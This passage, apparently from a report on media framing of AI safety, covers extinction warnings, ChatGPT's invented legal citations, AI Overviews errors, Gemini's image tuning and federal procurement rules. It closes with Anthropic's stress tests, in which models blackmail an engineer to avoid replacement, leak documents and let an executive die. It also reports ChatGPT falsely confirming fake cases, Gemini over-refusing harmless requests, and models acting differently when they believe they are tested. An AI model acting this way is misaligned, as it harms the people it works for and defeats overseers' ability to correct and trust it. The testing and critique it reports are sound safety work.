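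The idea that myths sell has some historical support. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a study of extinction risk in British newspapers, cites research on the dot-com boom, when investors would fund almost anything with a declared link to the internet. But those companies promised growth, and it's less obvious that a warning of extinction attracts customers in the same way.

A second version of the objection is that established firms might welcome licensing, because it is a nuisance for a large company but may put a small one out of business. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group, said in October 2023 that large companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, open models. Altman's support for licensing fits this objection. TIME's finding that OpenAI had privately lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law fits it too, since a company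 might well want rules that burden its rivals and not itself.

One reply is that many of the people who signed the pause letter had no AI products to sell. The signatories included the president of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and relatively few worked at the leading labs. But some ran AI companies. Fortune (2023) named Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, and Musk had registered a new AI company the month the letter came out. A pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have given all three a chance to catch up with OpenAI.

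OpenAI's leaders didn't sign the letter calling for a pause that would have delayed their next model, but they did sign the May statement, which committed nobody to anything. This fits the marketing theory, although it also fits executives who sincerely fear extinction and believe that their own company is the safest one to build the technology. Hinton gave up a job, which is stronger evidence of sincerity, but he was 75 and had said that he was getting too old for technical work.

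The other reply is that the warnings are older than the products. The 2015 agenda cites a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The industry can't have invented the argument to sell chatbots, though it may have found it useful for that later. Some of the people who gave the warnings also founded AI companies. DeepMind's founders signed the January 2015 letter, and so did Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI that December.

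The age of the warnings is good evidence that the fear was sincere, at least at first, though there is also good evidence in the companies' conduct that they still pursued their interests. Neither shows whether the fear is justified. To judge that, a reporter has to examine the argument about goals and shutdown, which reporters can avoid as easily by writing about motives as by writing about Terminators. The critics have interests too. Yann LeCun, who accused the leading labs' chiefs of lobbying through fear, worked for Meta, which was giving its models away and stood to lose from limits on doing so.

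### How the coverage faded

In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy released a podcast called *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* Its introduction recalls the pause letter and the "godfathers" of AI touring the world. It says 30,000 "experts" signed the letter, although anyone could sign it. It then says people moved on because they started using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. This may well be right about the public mood, but the large counts of AI news stories stop in October 2024, so they can't confirm it for the press.

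The podcast's guest, Nate Soares, had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky the previous autumn. Soares put some of the blame on his own side. In a 2025 essay, "A Case for Courage, When Speaking of AI Danger", he argued that deeply worried people kept presenting their concern as faintly embarrassing, or swapped it for a smaller, more respectable-sounding one, and that listeners took their cue from this. His evidence was mostly his own conversations, including some with officials who were more receptive than he had been told to expect. Stuart Russell addressed another reason for losing interest, that progress seemed to have slowed after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. He told MIT Technology Review that nobody would put off thinking about an asteroid because it wasn't due until 2067.

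The warnings continued in autumn 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the statement's release, and the total later passed 134,000, about four times the pause letter's. Hinton and Bengio signed again, while the Associated Press put Prince Harry and Meghan in its headline.

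## Refusals, historical images and false answers, 2023 to 2025

Stories about the faults of existing chatbots and search engines, which any user could run into, probably shaped more readers' idea of AI safety than the open letters' warnings about future systems did. The best-known stories were about court cases that a chatbot invented and a lawyer cited, Google's AI-generated pictures of Black Nazi soldiers, and its search engine's advice to put glue on pizza.

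### The invented cases in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the deadline. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine".

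In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), reconstructed the events from the chat log. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue his side, and it produced general remarks about the law that cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me more cases", and it made some up. One of them, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, starts as a suit over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. A second invented decision cites itself as a precedent. Schwartz looked for Varghese elsewhere, could not find it and did not disclose this. When he later asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in two legal databases.

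Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm. He also ordered them to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. The penalty was due in large part to what the lawyers did after Avianca questioned the cases. They took more than two months to admit the truth, and LoDuca got extra time by falsely telling the court he was on vacation. Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had told the truth in March.

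The press also told it as a story about lawyers. Weiser (2023), in *Here’s What Happens When Your Lawyer Uses ChatGPT*, reported the case for the New York Times, and the legal site Above the Law (2023) joked that the headline delighted "tech skeptic lawyers everywhere". When Schwartz testified in June, Weiser and Schweber (2023), in *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself*, described his drooping shoulders and the gasps and giggles in the courtroom. In Entman's terms, the problem was fake citations, the cause was a lawyer who didn't understand his tool, and the remedy was to check. This frame was sensible, since lawyers were already required to check what they file, but it left out why a program would invent a case and then confirm it was real. Weiser and Schweber gave that question one sentence, explaining that such programs work out which fragments of text should follow others.

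### Why language models state falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller explanation. A model trained to match a body of text gets good at anything that follows a pattern, such as spelling, but not at facts that follow none, such as birthdays or the volume and page where a court decision appears. ChatGPT got the patterns in Varghese right, with a correctly formatted citation and a panel of real judges, two of whom sit on the court it named, but the citation leads to a different case.

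Kalai and colleagues prove that a model will make errors of this kind even if every sentence in its training text is true. They start by using the model to sort true statements from false ones, counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then show that the model's own rate of false statements must be at least

2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

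where δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and is usually small after the first stage of training. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. If the model can sort birthdays no better than a coin toss, the first term is 2 × ½, so nearly every birthday it states will be wrong.

Most training text contains some birthdays, so the paper also gives a more practical estimate. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate relies on an idea that goes back to Alan Turing, that the share of facts appearing once indicates how many others the text leaves out.

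The proof has limits, because a model can avoid these errors by departing from its training text, for example by answering "I don't know" to everything. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, defined hallucination in a way that has little to do with truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that is not in Wikipedia.

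Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined reward guessing instead. The researchers propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and basing the penalty for wrong answers on that threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

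OpenAI's blog post about the paper showed how much the scoring matters. On a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. Ordinary scoring, which counts only right answers, puts the older model slightly ahead. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would give the older model −51 out of 100 and the newer one −4.

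Reporters covering Mata in 2023 could not have read this paper, but some of the explanation was already in print. Karen Weise and Cade Metz had written in the New York Times on May 1, less than four weeks before the newspaper's first story on the case, that a chatbot trained only on accurate text might still produce falsehoods. The reports on Schwartz included very little of that explanation.

### Glue on pizza

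In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews, written answers that appear above the search results. Within days people were sharing answers that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, explained in a post titled *AI Overviews* that the feature was built to show only information that top web results supported. Hardly anyone had written seriously about how many rocks to eat, so the system relied on a satirical article that a geology software company had republished. The glue came from a joke on a discussion forum. Unlike the hallucinations in which ChatGPT had invented its sources, these errors came from using real but joking sources as if they were serious.

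Reid also reported that many of the most dangerous answers circulating, such as advice about smoking while pregnant, were faked screenshots. Her defence of the product's accuracy was weaker. She wrote that Google had found a policy violation on fewer than one in seven million unique queries, but that figure counts harmful or otherwise forbidden content, and an answer can be wrong without breaking a policy. She said only that the feature was about as accurate as an older one, and gave no number.

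In a Washington Post explainer on the glue answer, the programmer Simon Willison advised readers to "distrust and verify", as Willison (2024) noted on his blog. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, compared the episode to the pranks that once made George W. Bush's biography the top result for "miserable failure". The comparison is a little unfair, since the forum post and the satirical article were not attempts to fool Google. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* focused more on Google's power over the rest of the web, and 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* dismissed Reid's post as "excuses". Both sites focused on who would still visit the websites that Google was summarising, which is an important question but has little to do with why the answers were wrong.

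### Gemini's historical images

Google had also been embarrassed in February 2024, when its chatbot Gemini started making pictures of people. Users found that it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and sometimes refused to draw white people. Google switched off pictures of people on February 22. The next day, Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

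The tuning was meant to correct a fault in image generators, which learn from pictures on the web and so tend to produce a white man when asked for a doctor or a chief executive. Google didn't describe its correction in detail, but a common method is to edit the request before it reaches the image generator. In 2022, OpenAI had announced a similar correction to its own generator for requests that described a person without giving a race or gender.

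Suppose the rule is to add a random ethnicity whenever a request doesn't mention one. "A football player" becomes "a South Asian football player", and over many requests the pictures look more like the world's population. The rule also applies to "a German soldier in 1943", because it checks only for words about ethnicity, even though the date and country already indicate what the soldier should look like. An exception for soldiers wouldn't fix the same problem with popes and Vikings. The developers wanted variety wherever it made sense, but it is hard to write a rule that specifies where that is.

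The refusals probably had a separate cause, similar to what makes a chatbot refuse to explain how to kill a frozen process. A model that has learned to be careful with requests about race may turn down "a white family" because the request mentions race. But users reported that Gemini would draw a Black family when asked, which this doesn't explain. Raghavan wrote that the model became more cautious "over time" but gave no reason, and few reporters seem to have pressed him for one. *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity*, a news story carried by Value the Markets, at least called his explanation "partial".

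### How different outlets explained the images

Most outlets relied on Raghavan's post to explain how Gemini had produced the images, so their coverage differed mainly in what they thought had gone wrong. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described images "often downplaying or even ignoring White people". The New York Post used "absurdly woke" in a headline. If the problem is contempt for white people, the cause is the politics of the people who built the tool, and the remedy is to make them change or to stop buying from them.

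Technology sites mostly treated the pictures as an engineering mistake. SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) called the fault a "bug". Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* and Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* reported that Google had tuned the feature too far. The remedy in this coverage was Google's own plan to test the feature more and switch it back on. These articles came closest to the actual cause, although "bug" suggests a coding error that a programmer can find and delete.

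Left-leaning outlets had a harder time covering the episode, because they had spent years reporting the fault that Google was trying to correct. NPR, whose audience is mostly liberal, stayed close to the company's account in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024). It reported that Google blamed its fine-tuning, and it quoted a memo in which Sundar Pichai told staff that the responses had "shown bias" and promised better testing and launch procedures. Vox treated the episode as a dispute about values, since people disagree about whether a picture generator should show the world as it is or as they would like it to be. People do disagree about this for pictures of chief executives, but that does less to explain the pictures of Nazi soldiers, which nobody at Google wanted.

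Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reported both a charge of "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture and the view that the company had made a good-faith mistake. Both can be true. Google wanted a correction because of its values, but such a correction is hard to specify, which is why Gemini produced images of Black Nazis.

### The order against "woke AI"

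The political version of the story became federal policy on July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order's first example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Its second is "another AI model" that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, and its third is a model that would not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order names no products, but all three examples match complaints about Gemini from February 2024, so they may describe one product in one month rather than a pattern across the industry.

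According to the order, the cause was training "to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy", where DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Google's account suggests that Gemini broke the first principle by accident. Whether it broke the second depends on whether showing a range of people counts as an ideological judgement, which the order plainly assumes it does.

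In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order when they buy language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor of a language model for its acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Contracts must let the agency terminate if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and under the order the vendor then pays the cost of removing the system. The rules don't bind national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply them there, and they lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

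An agency may also ask for hidden instructions, details of content filters and the results of tests for political bias. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* stated in its headline that vendors must measure their models' political bias, but those tests are optional. The compulsory summary often includes scores on standard tests, most of which reward guessing. The order requires models to admit uncertainty, but an agency that wants to check whether a model does so will probably have to ask for more than the summary.

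Contract terms have softened since then. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, proposed a clause that would have stopped models from refusing government requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, note that the clause also barred vendors from embedding partisan judgements through training data, fine-tuning or hidden instructions. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

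The version that took effect on October 19 drops the ban on partisan judgements. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The government may still run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. The Pentagon returned to the order's wording the same week. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo stating that compliance is mandatory and providing contract templates for both principles.

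### What the product stories left out

The order and much of the coverage were based on the assumption that a company with the right values would produce the right model. Elon Musk wanted Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to be less politically correct than its rivals. But in July 2025, two weeks before Trump signed the order, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed instructions that included telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Google and xAI had opposite politics but made much the same mistake. Each gave its system a short instruction to correct a fault, and the system applied it in situations the company had not considered.

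The October 2026 clause reflects vendors' limited control over their models better than most of the news stories did. It requires reasonable efforts, which makes sense if no vendor can guarantee what its model will write. Vendors also have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias or weakens a model's safeguards, which allows for the possibility that an update meant to improve one thing will damage another.

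The other omission is what these failures imply for more capable systems. Google learned about its pictures because users could see that they were wrong, and training on human ratings depends on the same ability. Avianca's lawyers had to do some searching to expose even the fake cases, which contained what Castel called "gibberish". Raters will miss more faults as systems take on work that is too hard for people to judge. In July 2023, two weeks after Castel's ruling, OpenAI wrote that its methods relied on human supervision and would not scale to systems much smarter than people, and it set up a team to find better ones. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in the same week of May 2024 that Google launched AI Overviews, and Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Newspapers covered the departures, but a reader could easily follow that story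 and the one about the glue without learning that they were related.

Gemini's pictures are only weak evidence for this worry. Google could see the fault and turned the feature off within days, and if a badly written rule was the cause, the system was following its instructions. The episode shows that a large company can misjudge the effect of a simple correction, but not whether a much more capable system would resist being corrected.

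### The case for covering these faults

Reporters had good reasons to prefer these stories to speculation about future systems. People had already been harmed, and anyone could check the evidence, which were also ProPublica's reasons for investigating COMPAS. The harms Castel listed from fake cases include wasting the opponent's money and the court's time, and possibly depriving the client of the chance to make real arguments. Schwartz's prompts were in the court file, and anyone could test Gemini's image feature while it was running. Publicity also led Google to pause the pictures within days and make more than a dozen changes to AI Overviews.

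The stories could have explained the cause without dropping any of this. A short news item has room for a sentence saying that Google had asked for variety and got it in the wrong places, and Engadget published roughly that. It could have added that developers can't reliably predict how far a correction's effects will spread. The complaint that reporters left out misalignment is therefore fair for much of the Gemini coverage, though more so for the political stories than the technical ones.

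These faults have changed since then, but none has gone away. By late 2025 Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had collected more than 500 court cases involving material that AI had invented. Chatbots can now search for a citation before giving it, but Kalai and colleagues point out that models are still rewarded for guessing when the search finds nothing. Starting with GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI has trained its models to give as much of an answer as is safe, whereas earlier models either complied or refused.

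Google let users generate pictures of people again in August 2024, starting with paying subscribers. In December 2025 the Guardian asked Google's newer image generator dozens of times for a picture of a volunteer helping children in Africa. All but two of the images showed a white woman surrounded by Black children, the kind of picture the 2024 tuning was supposed to prevent.

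## The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4, 2025

Users discovered that Google's AI had generated images of Black Nazi soldiers and recommended putting glue on pizza, but Anthropic found the best-known fault of its model Claude Opus 4 itself, by testing for misbehavior. When the company released the model on May 22, 2025, it also published a 120-page safety report. About half a page described a stress test, a contrived situation that researchers set up to see whether a model will misbehave. In this one, the model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair so that the engineer would not replace it.

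### How the test worked

Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails to read. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a newer system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

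When it had more options, the model tended to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. To elicit blackmail, the testers removed those options, so it could only threaten the engineer or accept replacement. It made the threat in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values, and more often when the new system's values seemed to differ. Earlier Claude models also resorted to blackmail, but less often.

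The same report described extreme actions of this kind as "rare and difficult to elicit". "Rare" refers to the model's behaviour across everything the testers tried, while the 84% is the rate within one situation they had built to produce blackmail. Anthropic found that the model nearly always described its actions openly. It concluded that such behaviour was not a major new risk, though it expected people to give a more capable model more power to act.

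Another finding in the report was arguably more serious. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally. Anthropic attributed most of what Apollo saw to a fault that made the early version too obedient to harmful instructions. It believed it had largely fixed this, but had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version. Several news stories mentioned Apollo's advice, but most headlines were about the blackmail, which Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, called one of the "most entertaining details" in the report.

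### The follow-up on 16 models

On June 20 Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, as Zeff (2025) reported in *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*. The researchers gave each model a goal, such as serving American interests, and control of the email at an invented firm called Summit Bridge. The model then learned that an executive named Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to send the evidence to the whole board and added, "You have 5 minutes," in a message that CBS News quoted on *60 Minutes* that November.

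All 16 models chose blackmail at least some of the time. iAfrica and NDTV reported these rates:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12%, in an adjusted test |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9%, in an adjusted test |
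| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1%, in an adjusted test |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misunderstood the original instructions, so the researchers left them out of the main results and tested them on an adjusted version. Their low blackmail rates may reflect better training, but they are hard to compare with the other models' rates because the test was different.

When the researchers explicitly told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, according to Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025). In another variation, they removed the threat to the model and left only a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's plans, with a chance to leak confidential documents. Lawfare reported that every model leaked at least occasionally, from 4% of runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for GPT-4.1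 and Google's models. The models therefore misbehaved seriously even without a threat of shutdown, although most headlines were about self-preservation.

In the most extreme variation, a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die, and most of the models did so in some runs. Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025) reported that this set-up had been described as "extremely contrived". Fox 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* put the result in its headline and explained in the text that the scenarios were fictional.

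The researchers also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that the model was just playing along with an obvious fiction. But a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how it reached its answer, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

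### From the report to the headline

Press accounts of the May test had to convey four main conditions: the company was invented, the instructions mentioned long-term goals, the model had only two options, and the blackmail rate applied only to that set-up. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) opened with a model that could "scheme, deceive and attempt to blackmail humans when faced with shutdown". The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* opened more cautiously, saying the model was "sometimes willing" to do such things. Nolan's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Fortune, 2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived". Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* had the most lurid opening, describing a model that has the ability to blackmail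 developers and "isn't afraid to use it".

| | Axios | Nolan | BBC | Fox Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the situation was invented | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How often the model chose blackmail | "On multiple occasions" | "In most of these scenarios" | "Often" | 84% |
| Says it had only two options | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the instruction about long-term consequences | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
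| Says other companies' models do it | No | No | Yes, quoting a researcher | No |

The openings of the stories are a poor guide to how well the rest described the test. Fox Business gave the most complete account, with the exact rate and all the main conditions. The BBC reported that extreme behaviour was "rare", but not that it occurred in most runs of this test. Axios called the emails fictional but said they were about the model's "creators", so a reader could easily think the target was an Anthropic employee.

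The headlines left out more of the test's conditions than the articles did. Ynet's *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *New AI Model Would Rather Ruin Your Life Than Be Turned Off* both described the test more carefully in the text. The Decoder reported in its headline that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed an engineer, as if the engineer were real, but the article was about simulated threats.

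The order in which reports drop the test's conditions affects how readers misunderstand the result. A complete version might read, "At an invented company, told to consider its long-term goals and left with only blackmail or replacement, the model chose blackmail in 84% of runs." Without the two options, it becomes "In a simulated office, the model blackmailed an engineer in 84% of runs." Readers will suppose that the model preferred blackmail to asking politely, which is the opposite of what Anthropic found. Without the simulation, it becomes "blackmails engineers 84% of the time", which sounds like a record of the model's behaviour at work. Without the rate, it becomes "AI model blackmailed engineer", which reads like news of an actual event with a victim.

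Journalists also misreported the June study. Çelebi (2025), in *Anthropic finds*, reported on Dataconomy that "96% of top AI models" had chosen blackmail. That can't be right, because 96% of the 16 models isn't a whole number. The figure was the share of runs in which the worst models chose blackmail. NDTV gave it as 96% of "scenarios" and wrote that Claude Opus 4 had "blackmailed developers". iAfrica reported that the models had potential alternatives, but the researchers had designed the test so that the only alternative to blackmail was failure.

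The June stories corrected one false impression from May, that only Claude had this problem. TechCrunch mentioned other companies' models in its headline, and Futurism listed several by name. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that correction, and some critics saw the whole exercise as advertising. But if newspapers cover only the faults that companies disclose, the company that tests its models most openly will look the most dangerous. Five days after the release, Fortune (2025) asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being as open. Nolan had already noted that Google and OpenAI had been criticized for publishing safety reports late or not at all.

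In Entman's terms, the May stories defined a clear problem but gave hardly any cause. Fox Business came closest to a remedy when it reported that the model's "concerning behavior" had led Anthropic to release it under stricter safeguards. Those safeguards would not have stopped a threatening email, because they are meant, as the article explained, to stop people from stealing the model or using it to make weapons. A longer feature on lying and scheming models, which Fortune (2025) ran at the end of June, discussed causes and remedies. It blamed competition for leaving companies little time to test, and noted that the European Union's AI law deals mainly with how people use models, not with how models misbehave.

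### The comparison with talking apes

In July 2025 a dozen researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, criticised this whole line of research. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The press was delighted, and many scientists thought conversation with animals was close.

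The psychologist Herb Terrace expected to confirm this with his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He recorded every session and counted the signs instead of collecting the best ones. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of begging for an orange, and Nim had apparently learned that making a lot of signs got him food. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

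Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming AI has the same weaknesses. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often without a control condition, and have not agreed on what would count as scheming. They also describe models as "willing" or "pretending" when a more mundane explanation might be enough. One of the paper's examples is the TaskRabbit story that the New York Times told in 2023. A researcher had suggested that GPT-4 use TaskRabbit, and had browsed the site for it.

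Critics of the blackmail test object that its designers removed the other ways to meet the goal and put the model under heavy pressure. The result shows that a model can write a blackmail note, but gives little idea of how often one would do so in a real office. The critics suggest checking whether the menacing story affects the result. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, may waver between the two. Nobody would find that frightening, but a model with conflicting instructions about shutting itself down may be doing the same thing.

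The paper also complains that the press reports such research "with great fanfare", often with references to Skynet. In *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, published by Ars Technica, Edwards (2025) similarly described the stories as "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile". David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, went further, objecting in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* that the researchers had to "iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get the result they wanted.

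Some of these objections apply less to the blackmail study. The follow-up reported rates instead of a single transcript, and it varied the threat and the goal separately to find out which mattered. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, acknowledged trying hundreds of prompts on Claude, in a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* He was shocked that the same prompts then worked on every other leading model. Sacks's objection is weaker against that result, because nobody had tuned the prompts to those models. The objection about real offices remains, because more runs in an invented company can't show how often a real one would resemble it.

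### What a stress test is for

The researchers reply that they wanted to find out what a model might do before anyone gave it enough access to do it, not to measure how often models blackmail people. Lynch wrote that the aim was to alert the field "before it manifests in the wild". Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, told Axios that models gain the abilities they would need for deception as they become more capable.

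Engineers test other things this way. A carmaker that drives a car into a wall isn't predicting that owners will do the same. But carmakers have decades of accident records, so they know roughly which crashes matter. AI developers have no such records for models that run an office's email, so a company can't tell from the 84% rate whether to expect one blackmail message a year or none in a century.

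Summerfield and colleagues accept that a harmful ability creates some risk even in a model with no tendency to use it. They think that risk is much smaller, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. The instruction that cut the blackmail rate only to 37% is evidence against relying on instructions, though only for a model in that situation. They also concede that AI changes much faster than chimpanzees do, and that waiting for every control condition could delay a warning until it is too late to be useful.

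The critics and the testers disagree partly about what would happen if each side were wrong. Companies may give models more access than they should if the critics are wrong, while a false alarm from the testers would damage public trust and may lead people to ignore the next warning. News coverage that leaves out the test's conditions makes this loss of trust more likely, because a reader who later learns that the affair was invented may feel deceived by the researchers, even though they disclosed it from the start.

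### What caused the blackmail

In May 2026 Anthropic offered an explanation that supports much of both arguments. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they now think the blackmail happened mostly because training had failed to cover such situations, rather than because it had encouraged the behavior. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations with a user in which the model had no tools, such as an email account. The model probably treated Kyle's emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way AI characters behave in the text it had learned from, often science fiction.

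This is close to the critics' view that the model was playing a part. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied only to the Claude character. But the contrived test also exposed a real gap, because Anthropic was selling these models to people who would give them tools.

When the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing a dilemma worked just as well with far less text. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved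 AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has avoided blackmail completely in the test. A perfect score may not show that a model will behave well in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to one after training on imitations of the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

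The test's fame is also a problem, because newer models may have been trained on hundreds of articles about Kyle and his affair and could recognise the test. Kutasov and colleagues mostly avoided this by running most of their experiments on models trained on text older than the June 2025 study. Models can also pick up bad behaviour from published research. Anthropic's 2025 report described early versions of Claude Opus 4 that sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from transcripts the company had released for an earlier study.

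### How the press covered the fix

The improvement did get coverage, much of it about science fiction. Headlines included Euronews's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026), Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Anthropic had encouraged this focus by writing on X that the original cause of the blackmail was internet text portraying AI as evil.

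Blaming science fiction supplied a cause that the 2025 coverage had lacked, but it was only half of the cause. It drew attention to novelists and away from Anthropic, whose safety training for Claude 4 had hardly covered tool use. The evidence that science fiction contributed is also indirect. Adding stories about good AI improved the model's behaviour, but the researchers did not remove the stories about bad AI to see whether the blackmail stopped.

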